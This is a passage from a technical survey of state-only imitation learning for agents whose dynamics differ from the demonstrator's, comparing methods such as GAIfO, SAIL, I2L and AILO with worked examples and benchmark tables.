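Better exploration also helps. *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2018) compared random exploration in a three-dimensional game with curiosity-driven exploration, which sends the agent towards outcomes it predicts poorly. Curiosity-driven exploration raised the median share of a demonstrated route that the agent could follow from 69 to 78 percent on a familiar map and from 39 to 47 percent on a new one.

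*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) reduces the need for exploration instead. The learner first uses the demonstrations alone to learn which kind of change to make in each state, then uses a few trials to find the action that produces each kind of change. On the line, the learner would discover "move by 0.5" from the recording, then match it to the action 0.83.

### Several actions for one transition

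An inverse model gives the action that probably caused a transition, which may differ from the action most likely to achieve it. By Bayes' rule,

p(a|s,s') ∝ P(s'|s,a) π_explore(a|s),

where π_explore is the policy that collected the data. Suppose action A reaches s' 20 percent of the time and action B 90 percent, but the exploring policy chose A nine times as often. Then A accounts for two thirds of the recorded arrivals at s', and BCO labels the transition with A. Uniformly random exploration avoids this. In the iterated version, though, the learner's own policy collects the data, so its habits carry over into the labels.

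Another problem is that when two different combinations of joint forces produce the same pose, a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict their average, which may produce neither that pose nor anything useful. Pathak and colleagues therefore add a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, and a penalty for errors in that state. This penalty is zero when the predicted state is right, even if the action differs from the recorded one.

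They tested this on a real Baxter robot that watched images of a person tying a knot in a rope. The robot had learned from about 60,000 random pulls on a rope, none of which made a knot. It succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a plain inverse model and 44 percent for a version that used the forward model only to shape the network's internal features. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the 24-point gain over the plain model is clearer than the 16-point gain over the other version.

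### Errors that accumulate

Even with good labels, BCO shares the weakness of all cloning, which is that errors can accumulate. Suppose the inverse model in the line example estimates the gain as 0.66 instead of 0.6. It labels both transitions with 0.76, and the learner's first action takes it to 0.45. A cloned policy that outputs 0.76 again ends at 0.91. If the learner instead uses the same faulty model at 0.45 to aim for 1, it takes an action of 0.83 and ends at 0.95, which nearly halves the error. The method of Christiano and colleagues makes this kind of correction at every step. The state-alignment method of Liu and colleagues, described in the next section, also uses an inverse model to reach predicted states.

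Pathak and colleagues add a network that detects whether the learner has reached the current target. The learner moves on to the next target only when it has reached the current one or time runs out. This also allows for slower learners, such as the one with a gain of 0.25. On an unfamiliar office floor, a wheeled robot using the full method found a location from a single photograph in six of eight runs, while a plain inverse model failed in all eight.

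Long tasks remain hard when the inverse model is unreliable. In real-robot tests in *TC-IDM* (2026), one earlier inverse model had moderate success on easy tasks, but it drifted over time on longer ones, such as opening a drawer, and failed almost completely on the hardest. A more stable model completed some of the hardest tasks.

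## Matching the states the demonstrator visited

A policy cloned from actions labeled by an inverse model isn't trained on the states its own mistakes lead to. Adversarial imitation does train the learner on those states, and if the discriminator ignores actions, the learner can score well with whatever commands produce similar states to the demonstrator's on its own body.

### Discriminators without actions

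GAIfO, the method of Torabi and colleagues, keeps GAIL's objective but replaces each state-action pair with a pair of consecutive states:

min over π, max over D: E_learner[log D(s,s')] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s,s'))].

Training alternates as in GAIL. The policy's reward is −log D(s,s'), so transitions that look like the demonstrator's earn more.

Matching the demonstrator's states works well when the dynamics are unchanged. On four simulated tasks, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which also had the demonstrator's actions. GAIfO did much better than BCO on hopping and walking. Torabi and colleagues suspect that the BCO learner strayed from the demonstration while it was still learning to stand, and so never learned to move forward.

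A looser version gives the discriminator one state at a time. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) used it to imitate across different bodies. A simulated three-link arm learned to reach for a target by imitating recordings of a two-link arm. The discriminator's only input was the vector from the tip of the arm to the target, which has the same meaning for both arms.

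They then trained a simulated humanoid on recordings of people walking. When the discriminator received all of the policy's inputs, including joint angles, the humanoid imitated the walking poorly and its arms moved jerkily. It did much better when the discriminator instead received the body's velocities and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. When the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's, the quality of imitation therefore depends heavily on which features the designer chooses to compare.

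### When the demonstrator's transitions are infeasible

On the line, the learner with a gain of 0.25 can make neither of the demonstrator's transitions, so an exact GAIfO discriminator outputs 1 for every transition the learner makes. The reward −log D is then zero at every step, whether the learner walks to 1 or stays at 0.

A discriminator that takes single states as input still gives this learner some guidance, because it gives a higher reward at the demonstrated positions than at the others. On its four-step walk to 1, the learner makes a fifth of its visits to each position, while the demonstrator makes a third of its visits to each of 0, 0.5 and 1. At those three positions the best discriminator outputs 0.2/(0.2 + 0.33), or about 0.38, for a reward of 0.98. At 0.25 and 0.75 the reward is zero.

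Real discriminators are less exact, which helps GAIfO. *AMP*, a method for animating simulated characters, trains a discriminator on transitions from human motion clips. *AMP* (2021) acknowledges that a character may not be able to reproduce those transitions perfectly, but finds that the discriminator still provides an effective objective for a wide range of behaviours. Such a discriminator can still rate a close imitation as more like the demonstration than a fall.

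The effect of mismatched dynamics on GAIfO varies widely. When Gangwani and Peng doubled the body's density from its default, GAIfO's return fell from 5,082 to −234 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and from 2,121 to 440 on Hopper. On Ant, doubling the density did not lower the return (3,452 before, 3,667 after), but halving gravity cut it to 594. Tripling the joint friction did not lower the return on a two-legged walker.

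A test in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* better isolates the effect of infeasible demonstrations. A simulated point had to travel eight metres, and an episode ended if the point exceeded its speed limit. Of twenty recordings along nearly the same path, ten broke the limit. The learner reached the goal in 15 percent of trials with GAIfO, and in 90 percent when training gave little weight to transitions unlike the learner's own experience.

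Matching single states does not solve the problem by itself. Gangwani and Peng also tested this method, and its return on Half-Cheetah fell from 5,974 to 923 with the denser body. On Hopper with tripled joint friction, it scored 810, close to GAIfO's 876. Gangwani and colleagues later changed the learner's mass, gravity or joint friction and found that VAIL, which matches single states, outperformed GAIfO. However, VAIL also limits how much information its discriminator can use, so its advantage may not come from dropping the next state.

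### Predicting a state to return to

Liu and colleagues designed State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning (SAIL) for learners whose dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. Its local part proposes the next state, and its global part compares all the states the learner visits with all those in the recordings.

The local part uses a variational autoencoder. This kind of network turns its input into a short random code z and then decodes z into an output. In SAIL, the input is the current state and the output is a prediction of the next demonstrated state. Training on the recordings maximises

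E[log p(s'|z)] − β·KL[q(z|s) ‖ p(z)],

where q(z|s) is the distribution of codes for state s, and p(z) is a reference distribution shared by all states. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second pulls every state's codes towards the reference, so the codes of neighbouring states overlap and the network has to predict nearly the same next state for all of them. The number β sets the balance.

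This overlap brings a drifting learner back to the recorded path. A learner slightly off the path gets nearly the same target as one still on it, and that target lies on the path. Suppose the learner with a gain of 0.6 is at 0.45 when it should be at 0.5. The predictor still outputs a state close to 1, and an inverse model of the learner gives the action (1 − 0.45)/0.6, or about 0.92, which takes it to 1. A network that smoothed over actions would output about 0.83, the right action at 0.5, and leave the learner at 0.95.

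The predictor also suits slow learners, because the target it proposes depends on where the learner is, not on how much time has passed. The learner with a gain of 0.25 cannot reach its first target, 0.5, in one step, but it can move towards 0.5 at full power and get a new target from wherever it lands.

Writing f(s) for the predicted state and g_inv for the inverse model, SAIL defines an action prior:

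p_a(a|s) ∝ exp(−‖(g_inv(s, f(s)) − a)/σ‖²).

The action prior is a bell curve centred on the action that should lead to the predicted state, and σ sets its width. When the dynamics differ, the inverse model first learns from the learner's own random movements, as in BCO, and keeps improving during training. The policy starts as a copy of the action prior.

### Measuring the distance between state distributions

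The predictor was trained only on the recorded states, so its predictions are unreliable far from them. SAIL therefore also measures the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of states the learner visits and that of the states the demonstrator visited. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

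Suppose the demonstrator visits the points 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, one learner visits 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and another visits 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Each learner shares only the state 0 with the demonstrator, so an exact state discriminator scores them equally. The Wasserstein distance to the demonstrator's states is 0.4 for the first learner and 0.2 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as closer.

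Computing the distance directly is hard with many dimensions, so SAIL uses an equivalent form:

W = max over φ: E_demonstrator[φ(s)] − E_learner[φ(s)].

The function φ assigns each state a number, which may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. In the example, φ(s) = s reaches the maximum. Its average is 0.5 for the demonstrator and 0.1 and 0.3 for the two learners, so the differences are again 0.4 and 0.2. In SAIL, φ is a neural network called a critic, and a penalty during training keeps its slope close to the limit.

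For a step from s to s' in an episode of T steps, the reward is

r = [φ(s') − E_demonstrator φ(s)]/T.

The critic gives higher values to states that the demonstrator visits more than the learner does. Subtracting the demonstrator's average value and dividing by T makes an episode's expected rewards add up to −W, if one ignores the starting state, so maximising the reward minimises the distance. Because φ may change only gradually, the reward can guide the learner towards demonstrated states it has never visited. As in GAIL, the reward depends on the learner's current behaviour. If the learner began to overshoot position 1, the next critic would lower the values beyond it.

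### Combining the two parts

SAIL trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It maximises

J(π) = L_CLIP(π) − λ·KL[π(·|s) ‖ p_a(·|s)],

L_CLIP(π) = E[min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)], with w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

The advantage A estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and SAIL computes it from the Wasserstein reward. The ratio w is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping w removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The last term pulls the policy towards the action prior with strength λ.

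In each round, the learner runs its policy, and SAIL updates the critic, the inverse model and the policy in turn.

The Wasserstein reward needs the action prior because a state distribution leaves out the order of the states, which matters most in cyclic motion. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator alternates between two states, s₁ and s₂. They use it to criticize AIRL, the reward-inference method introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As they write it, AIRL's reward for a transition is a sum φ(s) + ψ(s'). This reward can't make leaving better than staying in both states, because that would require ψ(s₂) > ψ(s₁) for s₁ and ψ(s₁) > ψ(s₂) for s₂. SAIL's own Wasserstein reward depends on s' alone, so it has the same limitation, and the action prior makes the SAIL learner alternate.

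The action prior needs the reward because the predictor and the inverse model can both be wrong, and nothing in the prior would reveal their errors. Liu and colleagues tested the prior and the Wasserstein reward separately and together on Half-Cheetah and a humanoid, with 20 demonstrations and unchanged dynamics. The combination did best, and the reward alone did worst. With the prior alone, the humanoid's performance gradually declined as it strayed into states where the predictor was not useful.

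Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) combine both kinds of information in one signal in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*. They consider learners that cannot practise and have only a fixed set of mostly poor runs. They argue that methods that match distributions through a density ratio break down in this setting when the runs barely overlap with the demonstration. They instead encode segments with a trained network and reward each state according to how close the code of the segment that follows it is to the nearest codes from the demonstration. Distance provides a signal without overlap, as in SAIL, and each segment contains the order of its states.

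### Heavy, light and disabled bodies

The table gives average returns over 20 trials for the six altered bodies that Liu and colleagues tested. The standard Ant and Swimmer, which supplied the demonstrations, scored about 6,200 and 333.

| Learner's body | Change | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Ant | Density and motor gear doubled | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Light Ant | One tenth of the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
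| Disabled Ant | Front legs three quarters as long | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Heavy Swimmer | 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Light Swimmer | One twentieth of the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| Disabled Swimmer | First joint 0.7 times and last joint 1.2 times as long | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |

In Liu and colleagues' own results, SAIL scored highest on four of the six bodies, although they write that it leads on all six. Cloning beat it on the light Ant, and AIRL beat it on the heavy Swimmer. On the disabled Swimmer, AIRL and SAIL scored nearly the same. SAIL was the only method that never failed outright, and its clearest success was on the heavy Ant, where it scored ten times as much as cloning.

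GAIL's Ant scores are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' view that GAIL is the method most sensitive to mismatched dynamics. Even on the standard Ant, where there was no mismatch, GAIL scored only about 300 and AIRL scored below zero. Liu and colleagues may have stopped too early for GAIL, since their runs used fewer than a million steps of practice, and Gangwani and Peng's single-state version of GAIL reached 3,217 on Ant with unchanged dynamics after five million. Of the three rival methods, only cloning worked on the standard Ant, so only its scores can be used to judge how much the altered bodies reduced performance.

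On the Swimmer, AIRL scored between 332 and 340 with the standard body and 68 with the light one, although the simulator had numerical errors in several of those trials. GAIL also did far worse on the light Swimmer than on the standard one. Both methods did much better on the heavy and disabled Swimmers, so the size and kind of change evidently matter.

### How much depends on the predictor

The heavy Ant is also the only altered body on which Liu and colleagues varied part of SAIL. With β at 0.1 or 0.05, the final return was about 5,000. It fell to 1,921 at β = 0.01 and to 282 at β = 0.2. When an ordinary network replaced the variational autoencoder, the return was −62, even though the learner still had the Wasserstein reward and an inverse model. On this body, SAIL therefore needed a predictor that generalised well in addition to matching states, and a designer has to find the narrow range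 of β in which the predictor does so.

Further training after pre-training also helped. At β = 0.1, the heavy Ant scored 1,219 after pre-training, when the policy only imitated the action prior, and 5,208 at the end of training.

Another comparison supports predicting states rather than actions. On Half-Cheetah with 50 demonstrations and unchanged dynamics, a variational autoencoder with β = 0.1 that predicted the next state scored 7,102 after pre-training, against 4,760 for an ordinary network. When the networks predicted actions instead, the autoencoder scored 231 and the ordinary network 4,813. Giving neighbouring states similar target states helps a drifting learner, but control depends on differences between their actions, which the autoencoder blurs.

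The predictor needs enough demonstrations to learn from. With five demonstrations on the standard Ant, SAIL scored 1,694 and cloning scored 3,958. With 50, both scored about 5,900.

### An ant that follows a point

Liu and colleagues also tested two very different agents, a point mass and an Ant. The Ant had to learn a route through a U-shaped maze from the point mass's demonstrations. They report that each agent can imitate the other, but give a result only for the Ant, which reached the other side of the maze in 80 percent of attempts after a million training steps.

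The agents share only their position in the maze, so the predictor works with two coordinates. It predicts the next position, and an inverse model computes an action from that position and the Ant's full 30-dimensional state. The designer has to specify which features correspond, as with the three-link arm of Merel and colleagues. The Ant also trained on reaching random goals from random places in the maze, so it learned to walk from its own practice and got the route from the demonstration.

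### What the tests leave open

Liu and colleagues tested SAIL only in simulation. On the altered bodies, they changed only one or two physical properties, each by a single amount. The demonstrator and learner had the same state variables and exact measurements of them, which makes an inverse model much easier to learn. They acknowledge that the task is harder without such low-dimensional states. A real robot may differ from the demonstrator in friction, delays and sensor noise all at once.

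The paper also did not test the closest alternatives, GAIfO and a single-state discriminator, on the altered bodies. Cloning, GAIL and AIRL all used the demonstrator's actions, so the scores show that SAIL handles some changes that defeat action-based methods, but not how much of its advantage comes simply from ignoring the actions. The paper also did not train a policy on each altered body with the true reward, so the disabled Ant's 3,306 could be close to the best that a short-legged Ant can do, or well below it.

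Staying close to the demonstrated states can also be the wrong aim. Cao and colleagues describe a robot arm with seven joints that puts a book on a shelf by reaching around the books already there. An arm with three working joints cannot make that movement, and it may hit the books if it follows the recording as closely as it can. SAIL has no safeguard against this, because its predictor would still output states on the recorded path and its critic would still reward states near that path.

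## Imitating a reachable substitute for the demonstrator

GAIfO and SAIL compare the learner directly with a demonstrator that it may be unable to match. In another approach, the learner imitates a substitute, which is behaviour that resembles the demonstration and that the learner can produce. Training moves the substitute closer to the demonstration while the learner imitates it. The substitute acts under the learner's own dynamics, so its actions are recorded and have the same effects when the learner takes them. GAIL already solves this kind of imitation problem well.

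### A lower bound that brings in the substitute

Gangwani and Peng call their version indirect imitation learning, or I2L. They start from maximum-entropy reward inference, written as a likelihood problem. The model gives a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, the probability

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(f(sₜ,aₜ)).

Trajectories with a higher total f are more probable, and inferring a reward means finding the f that makes the demonstrations most likely. This requires averaging f over the demonstrator's state-action pairs, which is impossible with a state-only recording because it contains no actions.

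Write ρ* for the demonstrator's distribution of state-action pairs and ρ~ for the substitute's. I2L relies on the bound

E_ρ*[f] ≥ E_ρ~[f] − L·W₁(ρ*, ρ~).

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which SAIL also uses, and L is the most that f can change per unit of distance between two pairs. If f averages 3 over the substitute's pairs, L is 2 and W₁ is 0.1, then f averages at least 2.8 over the demonstrator's pairs, even though nobody has seen the demonstrator's actions.

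To prove the bound, let x be one of the demonstrator's pairs and x' one of the substitute's. By the definition of L, f(x') − f(x) ≤ L‖x' − x‖. We can match all the probability in one distribution with all the probability in the other, then average both sides of the inequality over the matches. For any such matching, the left side becomes E_ρ~[f] − E_ρ*[f], and the right side becomes L times the average distance between x and x'. The matching with the smallest average distance makes the right side L·W₁, and rearranging gives the bound.

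I2L is designed to raise the right-hand side of the resulting likelihood problem through two tasks. It chooses f by inferring a reward from the substitute, whose actions are available, and chooses ρ~ by bringing the substitute closer to the demonstrator.

The practical algorithm departs from this by ignoring a term that would favour substitutes to which the current f already gives high probability, and by treating L as part of the learning rate. It also measures the distance between states only. On the line, a learner with a gain of 0.6 has to take the action 0.83 where the demonstrator took 0.5, so even a perfect substitute is 0.33 away in state-action distance, though its distance in states is zero. Leaving out the actions gives up the guarantee, but it lets I2L accept a substitute that reaches the same states with different actions.

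Gangwani and Peng found that the gap between the two sides of the bound generally narrowed during training. For this check they took ρ* from separate experts trained under the learner's dynamics, and they had to guess L. The result suggests the substitute came to resemble skilled behaviour for the learner's own body, but it doesn't verify the bound for the original demonstrator.

### Five trajectories and a critic

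The substitute in I2L isn't a separate network. It is a buffer of five trajectories from the learner's own practice. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy for a few trajectories.
2. A critic g, a network with a limited slope like the one in SAIL, trains to give higher values to the demonstrated states than to the states in the buffer.
3. Every trajectory, old or new, receives a score, the average of g over its states.
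4. A new trajectory replaces the lowest-scoring one in the buffer if its own score is higher.
5. A discriminator trains to tell the buffer's state-action pairs from those of the current policy.
6. PPO updates the policy, using a reward computed from the discriminator.

Suppose the learner with a gain of 0.25 has a buffer full of runs that never left 0. The best critic is then g(s) = s between 0 and 1. In one new run, the learner moves to 0.5 and stops, visiting 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for a score of 0.35. In another, it moves to 1, for a score of 0.5. Both runs enter the buffer, and as better runs replace worse ones, full power at every step becomes the behaviour to imitate. An exact GAIfO discriminator would give both runs a reward of zero.

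The critic can be wrong about places that neither the demonstrator nor the buffer has visited. In this example, nothing stops g from rising beyond 1, so a stronger learner that overshot to 2 could outscore one that stopped on target. Once the overshooting run is in the buffer, the next critic lowers the values there and all the runs get new scores. The buffer's average score can't fall when a new run enters, but because the critic keeps changing, the distance to the demonstrator isn't guaranteed to shrink from round to round, though it typically did in the experiments.

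### What the discriminator learns

I2L takes its discriminator from AIRL:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

A high D indicates data from the buffer. The learner's own probability π(a|s) is known, so training adjusts only f. AIRL can't run on recorded states alone because it has to evaluate π(a|s) at the demonstrated actions, but the buffer supplies actions.

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term rewards the learner for staying random. For the optimal discriminator, D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the buffer's state-action distribution to the learner's. When their state distributions match, f(s,a) = log π~(a|s), where π~ is the policy that the buffer represents. In maximum-entropy theory, log π~(a|s) is the soft advantage of π~, which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state, where value includes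 a reward for randomness.

So f records which actions the substitute tends to take in each state, and those actions depend on the dynamics. For the learner with a gain of 0.6, when it is at 0, f is highest at the action 0.83, which moves it to 0.5. A learner with a gain of 1 that maximised the same f would land at 0.83 instead. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns of the same problem with this form of AIRL, and reports cases in which the inferred reward merely encouraged copying the original policy after the environment had changed. I2L uses reward-inference methods, but it doesn't produce a reward that can be reused under different dynamics.

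### Tests with altered gravity, density and friction

Gangwani and Peng gave each learner one demonstration of 1,000 states from a body with default physics. They then halved gravity, doubled the body's density or tripled the friction in its joints, one change at a time. The table gives average returns, with eight runs per experiment.

| Learner's dynamics | Method | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Hopper | Ant |
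|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | GAIfO | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| | I2L | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
| Half gravity | GAIfO | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| | I2L | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |
| Double density | GAIfO | −234 | 378 | 440 | 3,667 |
| | I2L | 3,975 | 1,988 | 1,999 | 3,319 |
| Triple friction | GAIfO | 2,883 | 3,858 | 876 | 380 |
| | I2L | 5,554 | 3,825 | 2,084 | 1,145 |

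I2L beat GAIfO in ten of the twelve altered cases, losing narrowly on the high-friction Walker and by about 350 on the dense Ant. I2L kept at least 70 percent of its return under unchanged dynamics in nine of the twelve cases, while GAIfO did so in four. On the dense Half-Cheetah, I2L kept about three quarters of its return, while state-only GAIL fell to 923. GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L too, although they were also given the demonstrator's actions.

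I2L still lost more than half of its return on the dense Walker and on Ant with low gravity or high friction. On low-gravity Ant it scored 1,617, compared with 3,320 when the dynamics matched.

The buffer's size hardly mattered on low-gravity Half-Cheetah, where a single trajectory worked well and 50 did not hurt much. However, the experiments don't show how much of I2L's gain comes from the buffer. I2L also has a Wasserstein critic, which GAIL and GAIfO lack, and none of the learners compared takes its reward directly from that critic.

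### An advisor in place of the buffer

In their 2022 follow-up, Gangwani and colleagues build the substitute one step at a time. They train an advisor, a policy that answers only one kind of question: from this demonstrated state, which of the learner's actions leads closest to the next demonstrated state? Formally, the advisor π_a should maximise

E_{s∼ρ*} E_{a∼π_a(a|s)} E_{s'∼P_L(s'|s,a)} [log ρ*(s,s')],

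where P_L is the learner's dynamics and ρ* now counts the demonstrator's states and transitions. When the learner can't make any of the demonstrator's transitions, ρ*(s,s') is zero for every action. The logarithm is then minus infinity for all of them, and the objective can't rank them.

To get a usable ranking, the method replaces the logarithm with a score from a technique called random expert distillation. One network has random weights that never change. A second network trains to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrated transitions. The two networks agree near those transitions and drift apart elsewhere, so the score

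r(s,s') = exp(−λ‖h(s,s') − h₀(s,s')‖²)

is close to 1 near the demonstration and falls towards 0 away from it. Here h₀ is the fixed network, h is the trained one, and λ is a positive constant. With a gain of 0.25, the learner at 0 can get no further than 0.25. If the score falls steadily with distance, the advisor picks full power, because 0.25 is as near to 0.5 as the learner can land.

The learner then imitates the advisor's choices through adversarial training. It needs this second stage because the advisor has learned nothing about states outside the recording, such as 0.25. Adversarial training rewards the learner for returning to demonstrated states, so it learns to continue to 0.5, where the advisor's next choice applies. The learner outperformed the advisor in all nine cases that Gangwani and colleagues tested on Half-Cheetah, Walker and Hopper. On the heavy Walker, the advisor alone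 achieved 7 percent of the demonstrator's return and the learner 50 percent.

Training the advisor directly would mean placing the learner in each demonstrated state to see what its actions do. The method, called AILO, avoids this by reusing the learner's ordinary runs. It gives each recorded step the weight

[ρ*(s)/ρ_π(s)] · [π_a(a|s)/π(a|s)],

where π is the learner's policy and ρ_π is its state distribution. A step counts for more if it starts in a state that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner does, or if the advisor favours the action more than the learner does. A classifier estimates the first ratio, and the policies give the second.

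I2L's target consists of runs the learner has made. AILO's target combines the demonstrator's states with the learner's actions, and the learner may be unable to reach some of those states. The learner that moves in steps of 1/3 can never reach 0.5, so it can never use the advisor's choice there, whereas an I2L buffer can hold the run through 1/3 and 2/3. But AILO can improve its choice at one state without needing a whole run to go well.

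### How the two substitutes compare

Gangwani and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated bodies with doubled mass, doubled joint friction or halved gravity, averaging six runs. The demonstrations contained only 1,000 transitions for the humanoid and 50 for each of the others. They also trained agents on the true reward under the learner's dynamics, which gives a rough idea of what each altered body can do. The table averages returns over the three changes for each body and shows them as fractions of the demonstrator's return.

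| Body | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Walker | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

AILO has the highest average among the imitation methods on each body, but its lead over I2L is small, and scores in single cases often varied by 0.1 or 0.2 between runs. AILO was best in seven of the fifteen cases, I2L in five, GAIfO in three and VAIL in one, counting ties. BCO did worse than AILO in thirteen. As the Walker's mass or friction differed more from the demonstrator's, AILO's performance declined more gradually than GAIfO's. Gangwani and colleagues conclude that one approach may not be enough for all such problems, and suggest blending the two ways of building a substitute.

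Part of I2L's lead over GAIfO in its first tests was probably due to a weak version of GAIfO. The later experiments gave GAIfO the same regularisation and reinforcement learning code as AILO and tuned its settings. On Half-Cheetah with the body's mass doubled, GAIfO's return was about 2,200, compared with −234 in the earlier paper. I2L's was about 3,800, close to the earlier 3,975. At half gravity, GAIfO scored slightly higher than I2L, 0.52 to 0.48. The demonstrations also differed from those in the earlier paper, which may account for some of the change.

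### Depending on the learner's own attempts

A buffer can only hold what the learner has already done. Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) described this problem before I2L, in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*. Their method stores an agent's highest-reward runs and trains the agent to imitate them. If the only reward in a maze is in a far corner, every stored run scores zero until the agent happens to get there. If a smaller reward is nearer, the buffer fills with runs to that reward, and imitating them keeps the agent going back to it. When rewards are random, the buffer also mixes lucky runs with good ones.

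I2L is less exposed to the first problem, because its critic can score a run that gets only part of the way, but it can still settle on a poor substitute. If the demonstrator steps over a low wall and the learner has to go round it, an unfinished detour is further from the demonstrated path than a run that stops at the wall, so the buffer can fill with runs that stop there. Runs that stay near the demonstration by chance are also a problem, because they enter the buffer along with whatever actions the learner was taking. AILO also depends on practice, because its weights can make a rare step count for more but can't supply data about a state the learner has never visited.

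The 2018 paper's remedy is to train several agents at once and push them to visit different regions. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) found that imitating one's own past can also help with exploration. Reproducing good experience was very helpful on tasks that are hard to explore, since an agent that can reliably repeat its best run so far can start exploring from where that run ended. Those agents could use a task reward to identify their good runs, whereas I2L can judge runs only by their resemblance to the demonstration.

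Some loss of return during practice is unavoidable. *MobILE* (2021) proves that even with unlimited demonstrations, any method that learns from states alone must on some tasks lose a total return on the order of √(AT) over T rounds, where A is the number of actions. The demonstrations show the learner which states to reach, but it has to try actions to find out which ones lead there. To keep its loss to that rate, it needs to choose deliberately which actions to try. Simple random exploration loses on the order of T^(2/3), which is ten times √T over a million rounds. Both I2L and AILO rely on randomness in the policy instead of choosing their experiments deliberately. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that without the demonstrator's actions, learning with no interaction is impossible, however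 many demonstrations there are.

The learner can also rely on interaction data collected earlier. Qu and colleagues, who give their learners only a fixed set of mostly poor runs, tested their method on mismatched bodies. The demonstrator was a Half-Cheetah with half the usual torso in one test and an Ant with two disabled legs in the other. Their method came close to the demonstrator's performance in both tests. One competing method that matches distributions failed in both, and another fell well short on Half-Cheetah. Poor runs can evidently contain enough useful pieces of behaviour, but a learner can't add missing ones without practising.

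In a related method, the learner's experience can limit what it imitates. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* weights each demonstrated transition by its similarity to what the learner has already done. In the test with fast and slow recordings of the same path, the feasible recordings averaged a weight of only 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.92 after 3,000. The 90 percent success rate in that test is an average over 20 training runs, and its standard deviation of 30 points means that 18 runs always reached the goal and two never did. All 20 runs used the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from the random starting networks or from what each learner happened to try.

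I2L and AILO may have the same problem on Ant. With high friction or low gravity, neither earned more than 19 percent of the demonstrator's return, although agents given the true reward earned 83 and 75 percent. The altered bodies could therefore walk, but the learners didn't discover how. GAIfO and VAIL, which use no substitute, did just as badly, so the substitute alone can't explain these failures. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the method only by improving exploration.

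## Leaving out what the learner cannot reach

I2L and AILO approximate whatever demonstration they receive, even one far beyond the learner's abilities. A designer with recordings from several bodies can instead have the learner imitate some recordings and ignore the rest. For example, the three-joint arm that can't reach around the books on a shelf could imitate only the recordings in which the larger arm goes over the shelf.

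### A score for each demonstration

Cao and colleagues select demonstrations by training a policy to follow them. The policy acts in an auxiliary decision process, the feasibility MDP (f-MDP), which has the learner's states, actions and dynamics. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the learner's state and the demonstrator's state at the same moment. Each episode starts where a demonstration starts and has the same length. The best policy in the f-MDP reproduces a feasible demonstration exactly, for a total reward of zero, and stays as close as it can to an infeasible one.

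Cao and colleagues find this policy by reinforcement learning and compare its run with each demonstration ξ. The score is

w(ξ) = exp[(−Σₜ γ_fᵗ ‖sₜ − dₜ‖ − C)/σ],

where sₜ is the learner's state at step t and dₜ is the demonstrator's. C is the highest total reward that any demonstration in the set earned, so the most feasible one always scores 1. The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. The discount γ_f is 0.9 in all the experiments. It gives later steps less weight, because a learner that has left the path tends to drift further from it. Without the discount, nearly feasible demonstrations would score almost as badly as hopeless ones.

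Every transition in a demonstration gets that demonstration's score, and training draws transitions with probability proportional to their scores. Cao and colleagues preferred this to multiplying the training loss by the score, because with a weighted loss the learner would learn almost nothing from a batch of mostly infeasible transitions. Any state-only method can use the samples, and they used GAIfO in the simulated walking and swimming tasks. Training the f-MDP policy took about 500,000 practice steps, compared with about 70 million for the imitation.

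On the line, the learner that moves in steps of 1/3 can at best reach 1/3 and 2/3 when the demonstrator reaches 0.5 and 1. Its errors are 1/6 and 1/3, which come to 0.42 after discounting. Suppose the set also contains a slower demonstrator's walk through 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The learner can follow that walk exactly and get to 1, so C is zero and the recording scores 1. With σ = 0.1, the faster recording scores exp(−4.2), or about 0.015, so 99 percent of the training samples come from the slower one.

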